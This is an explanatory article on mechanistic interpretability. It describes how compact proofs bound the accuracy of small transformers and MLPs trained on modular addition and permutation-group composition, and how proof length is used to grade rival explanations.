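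$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)\big),\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)\big)\Big)$$

The factor in front is the midpoint's signed distance from the centre. The pizza's main weakness is that this distance is zero for any two opposite points. For example, the pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums but the same midpoint.

Neither paper explained how the MLP doubles the angle. Nanda and colleagues ran their network on its inputs and found that the expected sines and cosines explained over 90% of the variance in the layer's output. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons from one network and observed that their combined output was close to 8 cos(2*t* + 2), where *t* is the midpoint's angle. Using either check as a proof would amount to brute force.

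### One box for each neuron

Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with vectors of length 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They fixed the attention on every token at one half, which left the ReLU as the only nonlinear step. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs until it was right on all of them. After examining one network closely, they tested their explanation on 150 others, trained from different random starting points.

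Almost every neuron in the main network responds mostly to one frequency and affects the logits at that frequency. Apart from a scaling factor, neuron *i* computes ReLU(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ<sub>i</sub>*)) and adds to the logit for *c* an amount proportional to cos(*kc* + *ψ<sub>i</sub>*). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase *ψ<sub>i</sub>* is almost exactly twice the input phase *φ<sub>i</sub>*. For frequency 12, a linear fit to the phases has an *R*² above 0.99.

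The doubling is already visible in the weights that Zhong and colleagues printed. If it holds, and each neuron's output weights are about as large as its input weights, a total of 8 cos(2*t* + 2) requires output weights close to *r* cos(2*φ* − 2), where *r* is the size of the input weights and the 2 is in radians. The first five neurons fit this well:

| Neuron | Input phase | *r* cos(2*φ* − 2) | Printed output weight |
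|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65° | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 98° | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 17° | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 114° | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 218° | 1.02 | 1.10 |

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later explained the doubling by analysing a simplified version of training for networks with separate input weights for *a* and *b*. In that version, a growing neuron's output phase approaches the sum of its two input phases. When both numbers share input weights, that sum is twice the single input phase.

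With the doubled phase, the neurons of one frequency together contribute an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{ReLU}\!\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$$

Now sort the neurons by phase and draw a box for each one, with width *w<sub>i</sub>* and with the rest of the term as its height. The sum is the total area of the boxes. Since the phases are spread around the whole circle, this area approximates the area under a curve:

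$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

To derive this, write *s* for *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 and substitute *t* = *φ* + *s*. The second cosine becomes cos(2*t* + *kc* − 2*s*), which expands to

$$\cos(2t)\cos(kc-2s)-\sin(2t)\sin(kc-2s)$$

The function ReLU(cos *t*) has the same value at *t* and −*t*, while sin(2*t*) changes sign, so the second term integrates to zero. ReLU(cos *t*) is also zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2. What remains is

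$$\cos(kc-2s)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos t\,\cos 2t\,dt \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(kc-2s)$$

Since 2*s* = *k*(*a* + *b*), this is the result above, and it is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

The scaling factor left out so far is cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2), which is the same for all neurons of a given frequency. If it is negative, the ReLUs are active on the opposite half of the circle. Shifting *t* by half a turn doesn't change cos(2*t*), so the integral stays the same and only the factor's absolute value matters. The logits are then proportional to |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the formula that Zhong and colleagues gave for the pizza algorithm.

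An earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), presented this as evidence that neurons are not merely on-off switches that detect features. In these networks, many neurons together compute a continuous quantity, and a single neuron's output means little by itself.

### Bounding the error without running the inputs

The boxes only approximate the curve, so a proof has to bound the difference. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two terms, ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 term contributes nothing to the integral, and because it is linear, a program can tabulate its effect for *a* and *b* separately. The bound applies to the |*x*|/2 term.

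The slope of that curve is never more than 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are, so at a distance *x* from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of the neuron's box by at most 2*x*. For a box of width 0.054, centred on its neuron's phase, the error in area is at most 0.054²/2, or about 0.0015. The program adds up these errors for all boxes, plus a term for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice the input phase. The total doesn't depend on *a*, *b* or *c*, so it covers every input.

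The bound also uses the fact that this curve repeats every half turn. The program can lay all the boxes over one half of the circle, which makes them narrower. The table gives the errors for the main network, as a share of the integral's average size:

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Assuming that these neurons contribute zero would give an error of 1, so Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous.

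Running the layer on all *n* inputs takes time proportional to *n* × *d*<sub>mlp</sub> × *d*<sub>model</sub>, where *d*<sub>mlp</sub> is the number of neurons and *d*<sub>model</sub> is the length of the vectors. This product is about 228 million for the networks Yip and colleagues studied. They aimed for time proportional to *d*<sub>mlp</sub> × *d*<sub>model</sub> + *n*, or about 69,000, which is roughly what it takes to read every weight and every input once. Bounding the integration error alone takes time proportional to *d*<sub>mlp</sub> + *p*, or 571. These figures show how the running time scales and are not counts of operations.

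The account holds for most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency for input and output (leaving aside neurons whose largest component is a constant). These 100 networks have 358 frequencies in total, and the actual integration errors are small for 295 of them. The median bound for those 295 is 47% of the integral's average size. The neurons' input may take the same form in other architectures. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports first-layer neurons that respond to a sum of two cosines, one for each number, across a broader set of architectures.

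These bounds don't prove that the network adds correctly. Suppose the four frequencies count equally and *a* = *b*, so that the scaling factor is 1. If each frequency ideally gives the correct answer a score of 1, the ideal total is 4. The proved error bounds add up to about 1.4, so the proof guarantees only 2.6. An answer that is off by three has an ideal total of 1.7 but could reach 3.1, which is above the correct answer's guaranteed score. The bound also leaves out several smaller terms, including the layer's biases and the path that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound on the logits as future work. Since a computer can run all 3,481 inputs in moments, the result matters as a method for bounding a ReLU layer rather than as a guarantee about these networks.

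### Why the boxes fit so well

The actual error is 10 to 16 times smaller than the proved bound. One reason is that the bound counts errors in full even when they cancel. Where the curve rises, a box centred on its neuron is too high on one side and too low on the other, and these errors nearly cancel. Errors can also cancel between boxes when a crowded stretch of the circle lies next to a sparse one. Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate these effects without much computation. Gross told Filan that they knew which points the network uses but not why those points approximate the integral as well as they do.

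For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049. They are about as irregular as the gaps between random points, so even spacing doesn't explain the accuracy. Chance doesn't explain it either. The average gap implies about 116 neurons, and 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of about 0.3, six times the actual error. The widths or positions of the boxes must therefore somehow compensate for the uneven spacing.

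He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained similar two-layer networks to add modulo 23 and looked at the phases of neurons that share a frequency. The averages of cos *φ* and sin *φ* were close to zero, and so were the averages for 2*φ*, 3*φ* and 4*φ*. If one writes the integrand as a sum of waves, the unwanted part of the neurons' total consists mostly of these averages, so the neurons' errors cancel when the averages are zero. A program can compute each average in one pass over the neurons. If the averages are also close to zero in the networks that Yip and colleagues trained, this could lead to a tighter bound that still takes little computation to check.

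### A correction from smaller frequencies

The integral also doesn't fully account for the logits. The pizza formula fits them with an *R*² of 0.86, but the clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, reaches 0.98. This was puzzling because these networks were supposed to use the pizza algorithm. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |*x*|/2 half of the ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an *R*² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula.

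They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron's input, usually twice the main one. Its phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Working through the integral for this part gives a contribution proportional to

$$-\cos\!\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

When *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, *k*(*a* − *b*) is close to π and the first cosine is close to −1. The correction then favours the correct answer in the cases where the pizza method fails.

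### The integral as a symmetry

Gross explained to Filan that the calculation relies on a symmetry. Changing the inputs or the candidate answer has the same effect as rotating the circle of neurons, and an integral around a full circle doesn't depend on where it starts. The substitution *t* = *φ* + *s* therefore moves everything that depends on *a*, *b* and *c* outside the integral. This leaves a single number inside, which must be positive for the proof to work. One calculation replaces separate checks of 59³, or about 205,000, combinations of inputs and candidate answers.

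This argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the network uses. The remaining number is 2/3 for the ReLU and π/2 for a unit that squares its input, and both work equally well. For a purely linear unit it is zero, and the method fails. Zhong and colleagues also got very similar results when they trained networks with GeLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

Filan objected that language has much less symmetry than modular addition. Gross replied that the symmetry is made up of two simpler properties: some differences between inputs don't matter, and the network treats many cases alike. He expected to find both in language models, for instance in how they handle synonyms. So far the evidence comes from arithmetic and from networks that compose the elements of other groups.

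To use the integral method on another network, someone has to find a variable that orders the neurons so that neighbouring neurons behave almost alike and each neuron's weight roughly matches the gap around it. Yip and colleagues describe this work as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be practical.

One could instead avoid the problem by changing the architecture. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied layers that multiply two linear functions of the input and have no ReLU. A three-dimensional table of numbers describes such a layer completely, so researchers can analyse it from the weights alone. Pearce and colleagues report that these layers perform competitively, but using them requires training a new network or altering an existing one.

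## Testing rival explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, combining two elements of a group. Two teams had studied networks trained on this task and explained the same network design in incompatible ways. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, proposed a third explanation and used compact proofs to compare it with the earlier two.

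### Composing permutations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects also form a group, called S₅. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and *xy* means first *y*, then *x*. The order matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the object in place 1 to place 3, but the same swaps in the opposite order move it to place 2.

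The network receives *x* and *y* and has to name *xy*, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. It has no attention, only a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons:

$$f(z \mid x,y) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big] + \beta(z)$$

Here *f*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is the logit for the candidate answer *z*, and *β* is a bias. Each neuron amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, one list for each of the two inputs and one for the output. An explanation has to describe the pattern in these lists and show why the neurons together favour the right answer.

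### Matrices or cosets

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For example, S₅ can be represented by the 5-by-5 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and restricting them to the four-dimensional space perpendicular to it gives the standard representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the standard representation and the sign, which is 1 for permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

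Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply such matrices. In their account, the input weights look up the matrices for *x* and *y*, and the ReLU layer multiplies them to get the matrix for *xy*. The output weights then multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *z* and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when this product is the identity, which happens when *z* = *xy*, so the right answer gets the highest logit. For the 5-by-5 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, and in the standard representation it is one less.

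In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation's matrix for *xy* raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They worked out how ReLUs could do the multiplication for one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers, but not for higher-dimensional ones.

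Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign. Instead, they noticed that a neuron's input weights take only a few distinct values. One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens if *y* moves it to some intermediate place and *x* moves that same place to place 1. The neuron's weights are:

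| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for *x*, if *x* moves this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Weight for *y*, if *y* moves place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two places match, the weights cancel and the neuron stays off. If *y* moves the object to place 4 but *x* takes place 2 to place 1, the weights add up to 4. The neuron then fires, which counts against every answer that moves place 5 to place 1. When the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero despite the mismatch, so another neuron with the opposite weights is needed to detect it. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify any permutation.

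The permutations that share a weight form a coset, which is a subgroup shifted by a fixed element. The subgroup here consists of the permutations that leave a particular object in place. In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, more than 99% of the neurons followed a coset pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly.

The logits couldn't settle the dispute because the number of cosets that contain both *xy* and *z* equals the number of objects that the two permutations send to the same place, which is also what the trace measures.

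### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the standard representation of S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of a regular tetrahedron, so it moves corners to corners. The vectors that Wu and colleagues extracted from the weights of a network trained on S₄ formed a tetrahedron. For S₅, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. They call such a set of vectors a *ρ*-set, where *ρ*(*x*) is the matrix that represents the permutation *x*.

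Each neuron uses two corners, *b* and *b*′, which may be the same, and a direction *a* that all the neurons in the circuit share. Up to scaling, its weights are

$$l(x) = b^{T}\rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a^{T}\rho(y)b', \qquad u(z) = -b^{T}\rho(z)b'$$

We can think of *a*<sup>T</sup>*b* as the height of corner *b*. The matrices only move corners onto corners, so each input weight is the height of some corner, with a plus or minus sign. The neuron in the table fits this form, with heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. What Wu and colleagues add to the coset account is that the network covers all 25 pairs of corners with equal total strength, uses the same heights for all of them, and has output weights that match. The whole circuit computes

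$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^{T}\rho(z)b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^{T}\rho(x)a - a^{T}\rho(y)b'\big]$$

Now rename the corners. Let *c* = *ρ*(*x*⁻¹)*b* and *c*′ = *ρ*(*y*)*b*′. As *b* runs through all the corners, so does *c*, only in a different order, and the same is true of *b*′ and *c*′. The sum therefore still covers every pair, and it becomes

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{c,c'} c^{T}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^{T}(c - c')\big]$$

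The inputs no longer appear in the ReLU. The logit depends on *x*, *y* and *z* only through *g* = *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when *z* = *xy*. A function is equivariant if changing its input in a certain way changes its output in a matching way. Here, multiplying *x* on the left or *y* on the right by another permutation only relabels the logits, so the right answer keeps the same lead over the others.

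It remains to show that this lead is positive. For the five corners of S₅, the product *c*<sup>T</sup>*ρ*(*g*)*c*′ has one value if *g* carries *c*′ to *c* and a lower value otherwise. If we scale the difference to 1, the logit becomes

$$\text{constant} - \sum_{c'} \text{ReLU}\big[a^{T}(\rho(g)c' - c')\big]$$

In other words, the network subtracts the total height that corners gain when *g* moves them. The identity moves nothing, so it costs nothing. If the five heights are all different, every other permutation raises at least one corner, which lowers the logit of every wrong answer. With the heights in the table, swapping two neighbouring corners costs 2, and swapping the highest with the lowest costs 8. The trace would treat these two swaps alike. (The sign representation needs only a simpler circuit, with two kinds of neuron and the bias.)

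Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's input weights have the form above exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Each earlier team had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons fit together.

The new account may also explain why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn some representations more often than others, a question they had left open. Their networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which multiplies the standard matrices by the sign. The smallest *ρ*-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. A complete circuit for the six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, more than the network's 128, and no network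 learned that representation in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs. The evidence is weaker for the representations in between. Their smallest sets range from 6 to 12 vectors, but Chughtai and colleagues describe them as about equally common.

### A verifier that does not trust the explanation

For the Max-of-K networks, Gross and colleagues built their explanation into the program. Wu and colleagues made it a separate input, a string *π* that assigns each neuron a representation, a *ρ*-set, corners, a direction and a scale. Their verifier *V* takes the weights *θ*, the group *G* and this string, and must satisfy

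$$V(\theta, G, \pi) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

It works as follows:

1. **Check the string.** The verifier confirms that the group really permutes each set of vectors, that all neurons in a circuit share the direction *a*, and that their scales are consistent.
2. **Build an idealized network.** Its weights follow the formulas exactly.
3. **Find the idealized margin.** This is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. By symmetry it is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so the verifier runs the idealized network on just one of them.
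4. **Bound the distance to the real network.** For each input, the verifier computes how much of the lead the differences between the two networks could remove.
5. **Count.** The proved accuracy is the share of inputs for which the margin is larger than this distance.

Suppose the idealized margin is 10. If the right answer's logit is 1 lower in the real network than in the idealized one, and the wrong answers' logits are at most 6 higher, the real margin is at least 3, so the verifier counts the input as correct.

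Most of the work is in step 4. Computing all 120 real logits for every input would take as long as brute force. The verifier instead uses the fact that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Let *h* be the list of neuron activations, *u<sub>z</sub>* the list of output weights for *z*, and let a tilde mark the idealized versions. Then

$$|f - \tilde f| \;\le\; \max_z \|u_z - \tilde u_z\|\,\|h\| \;+\; \max_z \|\tilde u_z\|\,\|h - \tilde h\| \;+\; \max_z |\beta_z - \tilde\beta_z|$$

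The program computes the three maxima once, and then for each input it computes only the lengths of two vectors with 128 entries. For a network with *m* neurons and a group with |*G*| elements, the total time grows as *m*|*G*|², compared with *m*|*G*|³ for brute force.

Gross told Filan that the symmetry argument explains how a network with idealized weights gets the right answer, while the distance bound explains how a particular trained network does nearly the same. He agreed that the distance bound was fiddly, but said the methods from Max-of-K had carried over unchanged to modular addition and to groups.

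As with the Max-of-K proofs, a false explanation can weaken the bound but not invalidate it. If the string lists vectors that the group doesn't permute, step 1 detects the error. If the string describes a correct algorithm that this network doesn't use, the idealized network has a large margin, but its weights are so far from the real ones that the distance exceeds the margin and the proved accuracy drops to zero. The string can't set the accuracy directly, because the verifier computes it.

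This also makes it safe to try several explanations. Wu and colleagues generated the strings automatically, using a clustering algorithm to find the corners. They considered clustering the most fragile step, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the string with the best bound. Every candidate gives a valid bound, so the highest one is valid too, whereas choosing the best of several results in an ordinary statistical test would exaggerate the evidence.

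### Bounds for half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. On average, the brute-force check took 2.20 seconds and the new verifier took 0.75 seconds. This roughly threefold speedup is well below the maximum factor of 120 that the growth formulas alone might suggest. Those formulas leave out constant costs, which matter when both programs finish in seconds.

The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound across all 100 was only 50.4%, because most bounds were either close to 100% or exactly 0%. This split is partly due to the method, which uses the same idealized margin for every input, so inputs tend to pass or fail together.

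When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that 45 networks didn't fit their explanation, and these account for the bounds of zero. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. The misfits had two kinds of defect:

- **No shared direction.** In some networks, *a* varies from neuron to neuron. After the corners are renamed, *x* and *y* then remain inside the ReLU and the symmetry argument fails. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.
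- **Missing pairs.** Other networks lack neurons for some pairs of corners, so the renamed sum no longer has the same terms as the original. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

They also tried two ways of turning the accuracy argument into a bound on the loss. Neither gave a meaningful result.

The method worked less well for other groups. With S₄, which has 24 elements, 48% of the networks didn't fit the explanation. With A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% didn't, even though Wu and colleagues had doubled the number of neurons. For both groups, the verifier still gave useful bounds for some of the remaining networks. Missing pairs were the more common problem here, and Wu and colleagues observed them more often in groups whose smallest *ρ*-sets are large relative to the group.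 For A₅, one such set forms the 12 corners of an icosahedron, which make 144 pairs.

Some groups, including those of modular addition, have representations that require complex numbers. Wu and colleagues suspected that networks use a complex-valued version of the same circuit for these groups, but didn't build a verifier for it.

### Whether a failed proof refutes an explanation

Wu and colleagues wrote a second verifier for the coset explanation. It averages each neuron's input weights over the cosets specified by the explanation, computes a margin for the resulting network, and bounds its distance from the original network. The margins were positive, but the distances were always larger, so every bound was 0%. The coset explanation also does not cover the bias, which is large in practice, so the researchers trained more networks without a bias to keep it from deciding the outcome. The bounds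 for these networks were also 0%.

They built no separate verifier for the matrix account. It treats the ReLU layer as a black box that multiplies matrices, so it offers no shortcut for checking that the layer does this.

These failures don't refute either account, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a better translation might give a better bound. They say their coset verifier may make stronger worst-case assumptions than necessary. They also wrote it while proposing a rival explanation, which is relevant too. All the networks they examined matched both of the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, including the networks for which the new verifier proved nothing, so those descriptions hold more widely than the new account.

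The zero bounds do point to a real gap in the coset account, though. It implies that a neuron's two weights should cancel when *xy* is in a certain coset, but doesn't specify how large their sum should be otherwise. Many choices of weights meet this condition, including some that would make a poor network, so the account can't by itself imply that a particular network is accurate. Wu and colleagues showed that it would guarantee perfect accuracy under several additional conditions, but the trained networks don't come close to meeting them.

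A successful proof is much stronger evidence. For 45 networks, the new explanation was close enough to the actual weights to prove that nearly all answers are correct. Replacing all the weights with their idealized versions also lowered the loss in every network that fit the explanation, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. But the proof doesn't show that this is the only correct description of the network, and another explanation might give an equally good bound.

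Experiments had been less decisive. Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering their networks and checking whether performance changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset account can't apply because 53 is prime and the group therefore has only trivial subgroups.

| Change | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
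|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The effects are in the same direction for both groups, so they can't show that a network uses cosets. Stander and colleagues had considered the last change especially strong evidence because it lowered the loss, which the matrix account didn't predict. The new account explains this without extra assumptions. As in modular addition, only the absolute-value half of the ReLU contributes, because the linear half cancels when summed over all the pairs of corners. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal.

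### Later work on group networks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed part of the account in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They analysed two-layer networks that are trained on every pair of group elements and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). They also proved that the neuron's weights take the simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed, with two vectors rather than a full matrix of coefficients, and that the output weights match the input weights.

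However, the theorem for general groups describes neurons one at a time. It doesn't show that the vectors of different neurons form a finite set that the group permutes, or that the network covers every pair, and the verifier needs both. He et al. describe the neurons' joint behaviour only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. There the phases spread evenly around a circle, which resembles the integral in modular addition more than a finite set of vectors.

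The number of neurons a circuit needs may also only partly explain why networks prefer some representations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. In their setting, the order depends on how the inputs encode the group's elements, which a neuron count doesn't reflect.

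Researchers have also developed both older accounts further. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication tables in which some elements have no inverse. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) loosens the definition of a coset to include sets of numbers that lie close together on a suitably arranged circle. These approximate cosets exist even when the modulus is prime, so the test with 53 rules out only the exact version of the coset account.

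## Using proof length to grade an explanation

Wu and colleagues could prefer one account of the group networks to another because its verifier gave useful bounds and the other's gave a bound of 0%. Most comparisons are less one-sided, so to grade explanations in general, Gross and colleagues rely on the broader claim that if two proofs about a network are equally tight, the shorter one uses more understanding of how the network works.

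Gross told Filan that the tightness of a proof's bound measures how faithful an explanation is, and the proof's length measures how deep it goes, meaning how much of the network's structure it captures. He looks at how the length grows with the number of weights and inputs rather than at the number of operations. Running a network on every input takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs, and he aims for a proof whose length is proportional to their sum. With a million weights and a million inputs, that would be two million steps instead of a trillion. The integral argument for modular addition roughly reaches this target for the MLP. Gross thought most interpretability work was far from it.

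### Counting what a proof leaves open

To test the claim, Gross and his co-authors needed a measure of understanding other than proof length. They used unexplained dimensionality, which co-author Lawrence Chan developed. It is the number of free parameters someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. To calculate it, they separate the parts of the computation whose form the proof specifies from the parts it treats as black boxes, then count the free parameters across all the black boxes.

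Gross and colleagues give the example of a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers. Someone who knows nothing else about it needs a table with 64 rows and two columns, so it has 2 × 64 = 128 unexplained dimensions. The brute-force proof treats the whole four-number network as a single black box that returns 64 logits for each sequence:

$$64^4 \times 64 = 2^{24} \times 2^{6} = 2^{30}$$

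That is about a billion free numbers. The cubic proof uses the five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two, as the paper reports.

| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
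| Quadratic attention | 2¹² | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |

The values in both columns fall steeply from the brute-force proof to the cubic proof, then less steeply to the sub-cubic proofs. With sequences of twenty numbers, the brute-force proof has 2¹²⁶ unexplained dimensions, while the cubic proof stays at 2¹⁴ because the tables barely grow.

The pattern does not hold among the sub-cubic proofs. The proof with low-rank attention has about half as many unexplained dimensions as the first sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations. Treating the direct path as low-rank too should use more understanding, yet the number of unexplained dimensions rises from 2¹² to 2¹³. Rounding may explain the increase, since both proofs have 2¹⁴ when the numbers go up to 127. No proof in the table has fewer than 2¹² (4,096) unexplained dimensions, which is the number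 of entries in the copying table that all the sub-cubic proofs multiply out in full.

The correlation, which Gross and colleagues call suggestive, therefore comes mainly from two large steps. It also follows partly from the definitions, because a program has to compute the numbers that the explanation leaves open. A proof with a billion such numbers needs at least about a billion operations.

Some evidence suggests that writing proofs also reveals what researchers don't understand. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof and looked closely, he found something he had only thought he understood. In modular addition, for example, the loose bound led back to the open question of why the boxes fit the curve so well. Proof length is therefore useful for deciding where to look next, even if it is a rough measure of how much someone already knows.

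### Faithfulness at a fixed length

Proofs that use more of the network's structure often have worse bounds, but within a single type of proof, more faithful explanations are associated with better bounds. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Gross and colleagues avoided it by comparing networks using the same type of proof.

The paper uses proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, which amounts to explaining attention by a single direction, the size of the number. This explanation fits some of the 151 networks better than others. The ratio of the table's largest singular value to its second largest is higher when the fit is better. It averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130. The bound tended to be tighter for networks with a higher ratio. For the strategy with the clearest trend, a linear fit on the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in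 tightness (*R*² = 0.41).

The effect is modest. According to the fitted line, a network one standard deviation above the average gains about 2.6 percentage points of tightness. In the other settings, the same strategy gave an *R*² of 0.37 for five numbers, 0.23 for ten, 0.42 for ten with the larger vocabulary, and 0.22 for twenty.

The result also partly follows from the strategy's design. The strategy uses singular values to limit the error in the attention scores, so a larger second singular value loosens the bound. The experiment confirms that unfaithfulness lowers the bound, but it compares one explanation across many networks. Grading explanations requires comparing several explanations of one network, as Wu and colleagues did for group composition. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites that work and the modular addition study as evidence that more detailed explanations give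 better bounds.

### Causal scrubbing, node counts and description length

Researchers already had ways to test explanations, such as causal scrubbing, a systematic form of ablation that Chan and others introduced in 2022. Researchers state which parts of a network produce a behaviour, randomise everything their explanation treats as irrelevant, and check whether the behaviour persists. Filan credited the method with producing an unwelcome finding, that people's explanations held up less well than they had thought.

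Gross objected that the randomisation test measures only faithfulness. If someone offers the whole network as its own explanation, there is nothing left to randomise, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Penalising explanations for the number of network components, or nodes, they include works only if every explanation has to divide up the computation exactly as the network does. Otherwise, someone can define a single node that runs the entire network and be penalised for only one node.

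Filan suggested counting the bits needed to write down what the relevant part of the network does, as if compressing a file. Gross replied that if a network finds the maximum perfectly, its shortest description is "it computes the maximum", which is correct but leaves out how the network does it.

All these explanations lead to long proofs. If the explanation is the whole network, the proof has to run the network on every input, even if the explanation puts the network inside a single node. "It computes the maximum" is only four words long, but a checker who knows nothing more has to confirm it on all 16.8 million sequences.

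This is why the method compresses the record of the computation on all inputs rather than the network. That record can get shorter even when the description of the network gets longer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which takes a million multiplications. Someone replaces the matrix with a dictionary of 20,000 features, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and only 50 features are active for any given input. The dictionary contains 20 million numbers, twenty times as many as the matrix. But if the proof lists the active features, combining them takes only 50,000 multiplications, a twentieth of the original work.

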